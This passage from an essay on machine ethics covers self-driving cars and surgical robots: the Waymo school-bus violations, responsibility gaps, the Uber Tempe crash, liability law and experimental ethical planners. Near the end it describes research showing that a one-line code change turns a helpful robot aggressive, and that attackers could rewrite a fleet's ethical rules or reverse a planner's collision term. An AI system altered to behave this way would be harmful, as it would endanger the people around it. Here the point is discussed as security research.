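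In September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked the driveway the taxi was leaving, and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from the taxi's position. In Austin, the school district reported that Waymo taxis had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. In one case, a child had just crossed in front of the taxi and was still in the road.

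Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles in December. The district reported further violations after the update and asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving, but the company declined. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, opened its own investigation.

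The district's figure of 19 doesn't include the times the taxis stopped correctly, so it can't be used to calculate how often they failed. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. But even a small failure rate matters in a large fleet. If a company's taxis met 1,000 stopped buses a day and handled 99% of them correctly, they would still pass 10 illegally.

More reliable execution would have prevented these violations if the software had the right rule but failed to recognise the bus or its signals. If the software recognised them but let the taxi continue after slowing down or stopping, the engineers needed a better rule. That rule could require the taxi to wait until the lights went off and the stop sign folded away, and to treat a bus with hidden signals as if it were unloading. This would briefly delay traffic behind some buses that had stopped for another reason.

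Ethical reasoning seems unnecessary in either case. A machine that reasoned ethically about the children's safety would still have to recognise the bus and interpret its signals, and a machine that could do that would only need to obey the law. Machine ethicists could argue that an explicit principle about protecting children would provide a second safeguard if the legal rule were badly written. In Atlanta, a taxi might have detected the children even if it could not detect the stop sign. But engineers could provide the same safeguard with a simple rule to wait when children are close to a stopped bus.

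The Austin violations also weaken one argument for leaving ethics to people, which is that a company can correct a mistake in every car at once, as it never could with human drivers. That helps only if the correction works, and making a machine follow a rule on every street is often harder than agreeing on the rule. In Austin, the rule was clear and undisputed and the company knew about the problem, yet some of its taxis still passed buses after the update.

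### Sensing, rules and judgement

One way to classify these failures is to consider what would have happened if the machine had had the correct facts. If its procedure would then have produced a good result, the sensing failed. If the procedure would still have caused harm, and people could reasonably have written a better one beforehand, the procedure was at fault. A failure of judgement is harder to establish, because it requires showing both that the machine had the relevant facts and that the case required weighing competing considerations in a way that no rule written beforehand could have settled.

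By this test, the Cruise crash began with a sensing failure, because the taxi would have stayed where it was if it had classified the collision correctly. But the rule was also flawed, since it let the taxi move without accounting for a pedestrian the taxi had just been tracking. Good rules allow for sensor errors, so the two kinds of failure often occur together.

Robodoc is closer to a case in which only the rule failed. The robot had accurate information about the bone and cut the planned cavity, but the plan did not account for what the operation would do to the muscle. Other injuries are known risks of a worthwhile procedure. The nerve injury in the court case does not clearly fit any category, because the expert's explanation did not involve the robot and the court accepted that even a careful surgeon could not always have avoided it.

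The school-bus violations could have come from faulty sensing, such as mistaking the bus for a lorry, from a rule that lets the taxi leave too soon, or from both. Outsiders would need the software's records to tell which. The cause determines whether the taxis need better sensing, a stricter rule or both.

People were responsible for the clearest failures of judgement. Hospitals adopted Robodoc without good evidence that it helped patients, and Cruise did not tell some regulators about the dragging. Machines with ethical principles would not have prevented either failure. But three cases cannot show that such machines would never be useful, and these three attracted attention partly because something had so obviously gone wrong. A better test would be an injury in which the machine assessed the situation correctly, had time to choose and followed a sensible rule that did not fit the person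 in front of it. This might happen if a surgical robot protected the wrong margin as soft tissue moved. Such a case would be hard to find in an accident report, because an investigator would see that the machine had worked as intended and that the patient had suffered a known complication.

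## Who is responsible when the machine causes harm

When a surgeon cuts a nerve or a driver hits a cyclist, the injured person usually knows whom to blame and sue. A machine that causes the same injury cannot pay compensation or serve a sentence, so any responsibility has to fall on people. Some philosophers argue that in certain cases no person can fairly be held responsible, and they call this a responsibility gap. This would be a problem for anyone who wants to leave ethics to the people behind the machine, because those people might not be answerable for what it does.

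### The argument for a gap

The term comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from two conditions for holding someone responsible, morally or legally. The person must have known the relevant facts, and must have had control, meaning that they could freely choose between alternatives in the light of those facts. Together with a premise about machines from the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, the argument runs as follows:

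1. People are responsible for harm only if they had enough knowledge and control.
2. The makers of a machine that learns cannot fully predict or control what it will do after it has learned.
3. The people who operate it cannot do so either.
4. The machine itself cannot be held responsible.
5. When such a machine causes harm, there may therefore be nobody who can fairly be held responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn how people move around the building. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that it could not have predicted or prevented the delay, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation.

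Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong target, and they could not control what it learned later. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in such a way that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but do not understand enough to bear the blame.

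Sparrow argues that when a machine has little or no autonomy, responsibility stays with whoever put it in a position to do harm. He included the weapons of 2007 in this category, even missiles that selected their own targets within a search area. By the same standard, a bone-milling robot clearly belongs there, and today's driverless taxis probably do too, since they have no aims of their own.

### Fixed procedures, learned procedures and many contributors

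Matthias agrees that traditional machines leave no responsibility gap. If a machine works as its maker specified, the operator is responsible for the result, because the manual describes what the machine will do and so gives the operator control. If it doesn't, the maker is responsible. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded. Similarly, a surgeon who approves the wrong cavity is responsible for the cut, but the robot's maker is responsible if the robot cuts somewhere the surgeon didn't approve.

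Robodoc is a harder case, because the robot cut as specified but the surgeons did not know that the operation might damage the muscle. Matthias's rule would make them responsible, while his knowledge condition seems to excuse them. But ignorance excuses people only when they could not reasonably have found out. The hospitals could have waited for controlled trials, and the German court held that doctors have a duty to warn of unknown risks, which assumes that they at least know when nobody has ruled such risks out.

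Makers are less certain how a machine will behave if it learns, because engineers can read and correct explicit rules but have to infer a neural network's behaviour from tests. Matthias argues that if the machine keeps learning by trial and error while in use, its makers must allow it to make mistakes, because that is how it improves.

This describes the lifts better than it describes a taxi whose company trains a network, tests it and then installs a fixed version in every car. The company may be unable to tell what rule the network uses for passing cyclists, but it can measure how often the rule fails. Matthias dismisses such figures because, he says, even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, errors can still happen and the question of who is responsible for them remains open.

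That seems too strict. In the earlier invented example, a company whose taxis took the middle path past cyclists 10 million times a year would expect to hit 20 of them. It would not know which 20. But a drunk driver doesn't know whom they will hit either, and we still hold the driver responsible for taking the risk. A company that knows the failure rate and sends out the cars has chosen to accept that rate. The argument for a responsibility gap is more convincing when a machine fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

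A gap in responsibility can also appear without any learning, if many people each contribute a little to the harm. Suppose one team labels the training images, another sets the clearance weight, a third designs the tests and a manager picks the launch date. Each decision may be reasonable, yet together they lead to a crash that none of these people could have foreseen or prevented alone. Large organisations had this problem long before they built robots. The law often deals with it by holding the whole company responsible, which gives the victim someone to sue but may not identify anyone who deserves blame.

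### Ways to close the gap

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, ask whether the user of a self-driving car should be responsible for failing to intervene. They doubt that this is fair if the user had no real chance to prevent the crash, and argue that blaming the user for a death would then amount to defamation.

Their alternative is to share the financial cost among everyone who uses such cars, through a tax or compulsory insurance. The user whose car hits a pedestrian may have behaved exactly like thousands of other users whose cars did not. They all exposed other people to the same small risk, so they should all help pay when it leads to an injury. For a driverless taxi, the company could buy the insurance and recover the cost through fares.

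Insurance compensates victims without anyone having to prove who was at fault. But many victims and their families also want somebody punished. The philosopher John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. Formosa and Ryan accept that insurance will not satisfy this desire, but they still regard responsibility as a practical problem that regulation can solve, for instance by making the manufacturer or owner fully legally responsible for a car.

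In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argues that a self-driving car acts in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage it, rather than independently. *Instrumental Robots* explains that, on his view, such a machine has supervised agency, meaning it pursues a goal under certain rules while some authority can stop it or take control. To find out who is responsible for a crash, we should therefore look at what each person contributed.

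Companies took different positions on their own responsibility after two early crashes that Nyholm discussed. A Google car hit a bus in February 2016, and a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a lorry in a fatal crash that May. According to *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, Google accepted partial responsibility, while Tesla stressed that its customers had to assume "control and responsibility". Both companies promised to update their software. A company that can update its cars' software has considerable control over how they behave afterwards, even if it could not have predicted a particular crash.

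Nyholm's account works well when a company has a clear chain of command. It is less helpful when the contributors hardly know of one another, as when a car combines one supplier's sensor, another's map and software trained on data that a third company labelled. Calling their work a collaboration does not establish who should have noticed the problem.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens reply to Sparrow by proposing that someone of sufficiently high standing could agree beforehand to accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. Car makers have made similar financial promises. In 2015, Volvo said it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars crashed while driving itself. Such promises give victims someone to hold responsible, but volunteering to take the blame does not give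 a person any control over the machine, and a company could pay an executive to be its scapegoat.

Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap and think the difficulty is that too many people are responsible. The engineer, the executive who approved the launch, the regulator and the company may each be responsible for part of what led to the injury. It can then be hard to decide who should apologise, pay or resign.

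The disagreement is partly about what responsibility means. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps: nobody may deserve blame, nobody may be able to explain to those affected what happened, officials may be unable to account for it to the public, and engineers may not recognise their duty to prevent harm. Insurance pays the victim's bills but fills none of these gaps. Good records can help people explain what happened, and clear duties for engineers can prevent some of the harm.

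### Whether a moral machine would make things clearer

Critics of machine ethics worry that makers will use a machine's supposed moral abilities as an excuse for the harm it causes. This worry is the practical side of Johnson and Miller's objection to calling machines moral agents. Formosa and Ryan acknowledge evidence that people treat robots as responsible agents even when the robots plainly are not. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson fears that the public will therefore blame the robot instead of its developers or owners.

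Formosa and Ryan reply that people do not have to make this mistake. If a machine bears no moral responsibility, its developer, owner or user does. If it bears some, regulators can decide who is legally responsible for the rest. They cite Nyholm's comparison with dog owners, who can be responsible for what their dogs do without fully controlling them. A legislature could apply the same rule to cars with and without ethical principles, so giving a car such principles would not release its maker from responsibility. Describing the car as a moral agent might still help its maker with a jury or the public.

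Supporters of machine ethics can also claim that faults would be easier to trace in a machine whose ethical principle can be inspected, as the Andersons want. Suppose a self-driving taxi hits a cyclist, and its record shows that it estimated the danger correctly but gave more weight to the passenger's delay. Investigators would know that the principle was at fault. If the record shows that the taxi placed the cyclist 2 metres from the true position, they would examine the sensors.

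But investigators could learn the same things from an ordinary planner that recorded the objects it detected, the score of each path and the weights it used. The advantage comes from a readable design and good records, whether or not the machine represents anything ethical. A learned system that only produces a plausible explanation could mislead investigators, because the explanation might have nothing to do with what caused the action.

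### Whom people blame

People blame somebody even when philosophers can't agree on who deserves it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails but may have had little control over what happened. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology's reputation.

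In 2020, Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues surveyed 2,191 people from 78 countries for *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022). Participants read five stories in which a surgical patient came to harm and chose who was most responsible in each: the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or another party.

| What happened | Most common choice |
|---|---|
| A surgeon operating remotely through a robot cuts a major blood vessel | The operating surgeon (67.6%) |
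| A robotic telescope gives a surgeon false information, and the surgeon cuts a vessel | The manufacturer (69.6%) |
| A surgeon programs a robot correctly, but it puts a screw in the wrong place and injures the spine | The manufacturer (63.4%) |
| A robot plans and carries out a hip replacement successfully, but the patient's pain gets worse | The surgeon (45.6%) |
| A robot uses a cancer operation that it developed itself and cannot manage a complication | The manufacturer (36.7%) |

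The misplaced screw is closest to a failure of reliable execution, and most people held the maker responsible, as Matthias does when a machine departs from the plan. In the hip replacement, by contrast, the robot did what it was supposed to do. The surgeon had recommended the operation and supervised it without intervening. Only about 14% of people blamed the manufacturer, while about a fifth chose "another party".

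For the cancer operation, 33.4% of respondents chose the surgeon and 23.3% chose the hospital. Jamjoom and colleagues take this as support for Elish's idea, because they classed the robot as having made every decision. A third is a large share for someone with no part in the decisions. However, the story says the surgeon referred the patient for the procedure, so some respondents may have blamed the surgeon for that. A third is also about what each of the three named parties would have received if respondents had chosen among them at random.

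Respondents were recruited through social media or paid a dollar each on Mechanical Turk, so the percentages may not represent public opinion in any country. They were also asked to name the single most responsible party, so the results don't show how they would have divided the blame. Those who chose "another party" could explain why, and in 308 cases, less than 3% of all responses, they wrote that nobody was responsible. Few respondents seem to see a responsibility gap in these stories, although the form encouraged them to name someone.

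Jamjoom and colleagues also cite an experiment on cars by Awad's group. When a person and a machine shared control and both made a mistake, participants blamed the person more.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

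The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or some other object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. They had also programmed it to wait one second before responding to an emergency, to reduce false alarms. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving.

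The board nevertheless found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed through its poor assessment of safety risks, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against inattention. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

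Vasquez was partly to blame. She had a brake pedal and had accepted the job of watching the road, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. But the engineers and managers also controlled their own decisions, and had much more time to think about them. They relied on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, despite Bainbridge's warning decades earlier. Elish's term fits even though Vasquez was at fault, because the criminal blame went entirely to the person closest to the crash.

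The Cruise car had no operator inside to blame for the crash. In 2024, Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report with NHTSA about the crash. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report, not for dragging the woman.

### Liability for self-driving cars

Lawmakers have since tried to prevent the person in the driving seat from being blamed automatically. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, that person will be immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives while it is driving itself. If the car runs a red light, for example, the regulator can fine the company responsible for the driving system or withdraw the car's authorisation. The person must still be fit to drive, respond to prompts to take over, and keep the car insured and roadworthy. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The immunity would not have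 protected Vasquez, because it covers only authorised cars and hers was still being tested.

British law deals with compensation separately. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to find the fault in the software. This is close to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's proposal, since everyone who insures such a car helps pay for the crashes.

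European Union member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so a victim can claim from the manufacturer by showing that a defect caused the injury, without proving that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If a defect is likely but the technology is so complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

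The directive also deals with Matthias's main worry. Courts must take into account how a product's ability to learn affects its safety, and the preamble states that manufacturers that design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. They can't simply reply, as the lift manufacturer did, that the machine had changed since they sold it. But the executive who missed his meeting would still get nothing, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

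A victim still has to show a defect, which may be hard when the car made a trade-off rather than an obvious mistake. Suppose a self-driving taxi passes a cyclist at the legal minimum distance and the cyclist wobbles into its path. The court would have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect a taxi to leave more room. The moral question of how much weight to give clearance would then also be a legal question about what counts as a defect.

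The United States has no federal law that settles who pays. Victims sue under state law, usually by arguing that a driver was negligent or a product was defective, and a jury can divide the blame. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal 2019 crash in which a Tesla driver was using Autopilot and reaching for a phone he had dropped. It found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it to punish the company, and Tesla said it would appeal.

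American police have had trouble enforcing traffic laws against driverless cars because there was no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California has allowed police to send a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice gives the regulator a record of the violation but, unlike an ordinary ticket, does not carry a fine.

### Liability for surgical robots

A patient harmed in robotic surgery may have a claim against the surgeon for careless treatment, the hospital for poor training or maintenance, or the manufacturer for a defective robot or inadequate warnings. Haltaufderheide and colleagues found broad agreement in the literature that someone must be responsible, but no clear account of how hospitals, manufacturers and surgeons should share the cost. In one of the works they reviewed, the philosopher Edoardo Datteri distinguishes between who deserves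 blame and who should pay compensation, so a hospital could pay a patient without anyone concluding that its surgeon had behaved badly.

In American law, the "learned intermediary" doctrine often shifts liability from the manufacturer to the surgeon. A manufacturer that has adequately warned the doctor about a device's risks does not usually have to warn the patient. If the doctor ignores the warning or fails to pass it on, the patient's claim is against the doctor. The rule makes sense when the doctor understands the device better than the patient does and can decide whether to use it, but it makes less sense if the robot makes choices that the surgeon cannot inspect.

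Hospitals also decide who may use a robot. In 2017, the Supreme Court of Washington State considered the case of a man who was badly injured when a surgeon removed his prostate with a da Vinci robot. It was the surgeon's first such operation without a more experienced colleague supervising. The court ruled that the robot's manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, had a duty to warn the hospital about the robot's risks, and that warning the surgeon was not enough. A hospital needs that information to decide how much training its surgeons require.

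*Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in General Surgery* (Seifi, Sahrai and colleagues, 2026) still describes AI in surgery as a decision-support tool rather than an autonomous actor, and lists liability among the unresolved questions. Existing law can handle most injuries as long as the surgeon makes the decisions. It becomes harder to apply when the surgeon approves a plan and the robot adapts it.

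*Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes STAR, an experimental robot that sews together the ends of a bowel. The robot plans the stitches and begins once a person has approved them. If the tissue moves or changes shape beyond a certain threshold, the robot prompts the surgeon to decide whether it needs a new plan. The surgeon therefore has both knowledge and control at each approval.

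Suppose a robot like this operated on a patient, the tissue shifted by slightly less than the threshold, and the bowel later leaked. The surgeon had approved the plan, the robot had followed it, and the engineers had chosen the threshold. The patient's lawyer could argue that the threshold was too high, which would be a design defect. The manufacturer could reply that a careful surgeon would have seen the tissue move and stopped the robot. To decide, a court would need to know how much movement was visible on the surgeon's screen and what the manufacturer had told surgeons about movements too small to trigger a request.

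## Whether ethical reasoning can be built and tested

Anyone who wants a surgical robot or self-driving car to weigh ethical considerations has to build that ability and show that it works. Researchers have tried to do both, mostly with small laboratory robots and simulated cars.

### Three ways to build it

Engineers can write ethical principles into a machine, have it learn from examples, or combine the two methods.

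The software HERA uses written principles, each expressed as a logical formula that determines which actions are permissible (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017). People can read and argue about these principles, but someone must first put each moral idea into exact terms, which is the main difficulty with this method. HERA also treats every action and consequence as either happening or not. This suits a statement such as "the patient takes the medicine", but a 2% chance of clipping a bile duct is harder to represent.

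The Andersons' program GenEth learns general principles by searching for ones that fit example cases supplied by an ethicist. The Andersons have used it for a robot that looks after older people. Its weak point is the choice of examples. Winfield, Michael and colleagues warn in *Machine Ethics* that a machine may learn a wrong or oversimplified principle from biased data and then apply it in a different setting. For instance, a principle learned from cases where patients refuse their medicine may be useless for an unconscious patient.

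van Rysewyk and Pontier describe a mixture in their own chapter of *Machine Medical Ethics*. Their program, Silicon Coppélia, combines utilitarianism (which judges actions by their results), deontology (which judges them by duties) and reasoning from earlier cases. It made the same choices as medical professionals in six simulated clinical cases. With a mixture, someone has to decide which part prevails when the parts disagree, and a test in which they agree cannot show whether that decision was a good one. Another chapter in the book illustrates the problem. Gary Comstock and Joshua Lucas took a medical case that the Andersons had analysed with a list of duties, and reached the same verdict with a purely utilitarian method.

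### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote ethical principles into a car's planner at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). A journal published the work in 2023, and it builds on a 2021 paper about the ethics of risk. The planner repeats four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user.
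2. It sorts the paths by validity, setting aside any that exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It scores the remaining paths with a cost function.
4. It selects the path with the lowest cost, and the car starts to follow it.

Risk is again probability multiplied by harm. To estimate the probability, a neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and how far they might stray from it. The planner then calculates how likely the car is to hit them at each moment. This calculation leaves out other uncertainties, such as errors in detecting people.

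Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the probability of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the planner estimates that change as

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kg and are moving at 15 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by about 33 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h, so nearly all the harm falls on the cyclist. The planner converts this change into a harm value using

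harm = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from American crash records, separately for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The last coefficient depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The model excludes property damage, age, sex and quality of life.

A path's risk to a person is the highest value it reaches at any moment. If passing a cyclist would exceed the maximum acceptable risk and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time it would save by passing. Below that limit, the planner still trades risk against progress and comfort. If no path is valid, it ignores progress and comfort and considers only this risk cost:

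risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × inequality + w_M × greatest harm − w_B × responsibility

Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. Greatest harm is the worst injury that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It is based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off, and the planner can raise it to a power to reduce its influence. The responsibility term reduces the weight given to risks to people who created the danger.

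Giving the principles equal weights doesn't give them equal influence. In the earlier invented example of three paths past a cyclist, the middle path has the lowest average risk. If the planner gives inequality the same weight as average risk, it takes the wide path, with a combined score of 1.85 against 2.1. Greatest harm doesn't affect this choice, because a collision with the cyclist is equally severe on every path. In other cases it could dominate, because harm can be close to 1 while most risks are close to 0.

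Responsibility is the most contentious term. The planner works out where each road user could legally go, and assigns some responsibility for a collision to anyone who would have to break a traffic rule to be in it. Drivers also bear a little because their vehicles are heavy and fast. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that holding rule-breakers responsible will discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars that they know will stop. They acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs from someone running for their life, and that software has limited information to tell them apart. Because the planner ignores age, it seems unable to make an exception for a small child who runs into the road.

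In the preprint, the average divides everyone's total risk by the number of road users, but the formula for responsibility does not. With three road users, one of whom has a responsibility of 0.5, the two terms together multiply that person's risk by 1/3 − 1/2, or −1/6, which rewards the car for endangering them. Geisslinger and colleagues intended to rule this out, so the error is probably only in the printed formula. But an engineer who copied it could build a planner that favors endangering people who break traffic rules.

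### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, some recorded on real roads and some constructed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which did not account for risk. They left out responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the car, and they gave the other principles equal weights.

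The comparison covered the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Both planners that accounted for risk reduced it for everyone. The ethical planner kept the car's own risk close to the selfish planner's level, with clearly less risk to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The results appear as charts, without percentages.

The simulated crashes gave weaker support. Total harm to people outside the car was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to the small number of crashes and inaccuracies in the risk model. This matters because the lower risk was the planner's own estimate, calculated with the same formula it minimised. TUM (2023) planned to test the software on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR, but these results all come from simulation.

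### Learning to limit risk

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, combined written principles with learning. Their simulated car learned by trial and error, earning rewards for progress and reaching its destination and losing points for collisions. It also had to keep a risk cost below a fixed limit. They took that cost from the Munich planner, without the responsibility term. High-risk moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so they made the software revisit them more often during training.

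Li and Okhrin trained the car on 1,300 traffic scenes Waymo had recorded and tested it on 75 others. The table shows the results with the strictest of their three limits. The standard version had no limit.

| What the car learned to limit | Risk to others | Risk to the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to everyone (ethical) | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Risk to itself (selfish) | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Neither (standard) | 0.398 | 0.082 |

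The ethical version exposed others to 82% less risk than the standard one, but most of that reduction came simply from limiting risk. It exposed them to 28% less risk than the selfish version, and results varied so much between scenes that the two versions overlap considerably. The test was run entirely in simulation, and the car had accurate information about everyone around it.

Li and Okhrin also trained simpler designs of the software. In one that had no memory of earlier moments, the ethical version put other people at more risk than the selfish version under all three limits. Training software to account for everyone's risk does not guarantee that it will learn to reduce that risk.

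### Checking a path against people's reasons

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* adds a supervising program to an ordinary planner. The program scores the car's behaviour on a scale of 0 to 1 from three points of view. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, a cyclist wants enough room and does not want a car close behind for long, and the driver wants to arrive quickly. If any score falls below 0.7, the planner must look for another path.

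The researchers tried this in one simulated scene, in which a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road. Without the supervising program, the car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its destination in 35 seconds. With the program running, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The planner then reduced the penalty for entering the oncoming lane, and the car passed the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds.

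The program detects that someone has a reason to object but, as its developers say, does not resolve the conflict between different people's reasons. In this scene, the driver's impatience prompted the car to break a traffic rule. The decision was based on a threshold, whereas the German law on driverless vehicles refers such decisions to a technical supervisor.

A companion study, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), scored four simulated paths on a road with no oncoming traffic. The car could pass the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. When the policymaker, driver and cyclist were weighted equally, passing with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Other weights changed which path scored highest.

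The method probably selected the small gap partly because the car hardly had to leave its lane. It also averages each score over the whole trip, so a second spent dangerously close to the cyclist has little effect. The Munich planner would score the same pass by its most dangerous moment. This technical choice between the average and the maximum can determine how close the car comes to a cyclist.

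In a similar situation, Li and Okhrin's car stayed behind its cyclist, although the oncoming lane was full of traffic. Its developers called staying back ethical, while the supervising program's developers thought passing better balanced people's reasons. The scenes differ enough that both could be right.

### A robot that rescues others

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot, A, that tries to stop other robots from falling into a virtual hole. Robot A also had to reach a goal on the far side of the hole. The other robots stood in for people and could not detect the hole.

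Every half second, robot A simulated about 30 possible moves, looking 10 seconds ahead, and estimated the danger to itself and the others. Winfield and his co-authors illustrate this with a scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If robot A stands still, the danger is 0 for itself and 10 for a person who is walking towards the hole. If it moves into the person's path, they collide at low speed and the danger is 4 for both. When robot A's choice makes no difference to the person's safety, it does whatever is safest for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the person, so in this example it moves into the person's path.

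Robot A always avoided the hole when it was alone, and it always rescued a single stand-in. But when two stand-ins headed for the hole together, it rescued at least one in only about 58% of 33 runs, and both in 9%. In the other 42% or so, it rescued neither. The rule did not rank one stand-in above the other, so the robot tried to reach both and arrived too late. Most of its successes with two stand-ins depended on chance, when small differences in the starting conditions led it to detect danger to one of them first.

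An engineer could probably prevent much of this hesitation by making the robot choose one stand-in at random and stick with that choice. The robot would then rescue more stand-ins without any improvement in its ethical reasoning. The experiment also made the task easier than a rescue on a real pavement, because an overhead camera system gave the robot each stand-in's position.

Winfield (2014) wrote on his blog that the robot was not ethical in any formal sense, though even a minimally ethical robot could be useful. Critics have called such machines "safety plus". In their later editorial, Winfield and colleagues reply that someone who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole has acted morally as well as safely, because the act expresses care for the child. They accept that robots have no intentions, but say an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. This reply supports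 the view that ethics belongs to designers at least as much as it supports machine ethics.

### How easily a helpful robot becomes harmful

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, set up a game with two humanoid robots, one standing in for a person. The person had to choose between two buttons, one bringing a reward and the other a penalty. Only the other robot, the assistant, knew which was which. It predicted which button the person was heading for. It also predicted what would happen if it did nothing, pointed to a button, or went to one itself. When the person approached the wrong button, the assistant pointed to the right one.

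Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line of code, which calculated how desirable each outcome was. The assistant went to the rewarded button itself, sometimes blocking the person's way. Another change to the same line made the assistant aggressive, so that it pointed to the wrong button whenever the person was heading for the right one. To help someone, a robot has to predict what will benefit or hurt them, and it can use the same predictions to do harm.

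Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways an ethical machine could be made to behave harmfully outside the laboratory. A dishonest manufacturer could build in subtly exploitative behaviour, a user or technician could choose harmful settings, or an attacker could change the ethical rules of a whole fleet of cars. Manufacturers could remove the settings and encrypt the rules, but they doubt that this would stop a determined attacker. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk casts serious doubt on whether driverless cars should have ethical decision-making.

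The experiment supports the warning about security better than it supports the conclusion about ethics. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that an explicitly ethical car is much easier to turn into a weapon than an ordinary one, because a small number of rules control its behaviour. But nobody would call the four-term research planner described earlier an ethical robot, and it also has only a few weights. An attacker could make it seek collisions by reversing the sign of its collision term.

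### Surgical robots

When Winfield and colleagues wrote their editorial, they knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories. Besides GenEth and the rescue robots, they list a robot that guards a prisoner, one that refuses instructions that would harm it, and one that mediates between a patient and a healthcare adviser. The last can warn that the patient has reacted badly to a medicine before.

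None of the five performs surgery, and none of the experimental surgical robots described earlier weighs ethical considerations explicitly. The editorial's list is several years old, so a newer example may exist. Researchers who wanted to build a surgical robot that weighs such considerations would have little earlier work to start from, and the medical examples above involve conversation and care rather than cutting moving tissue.

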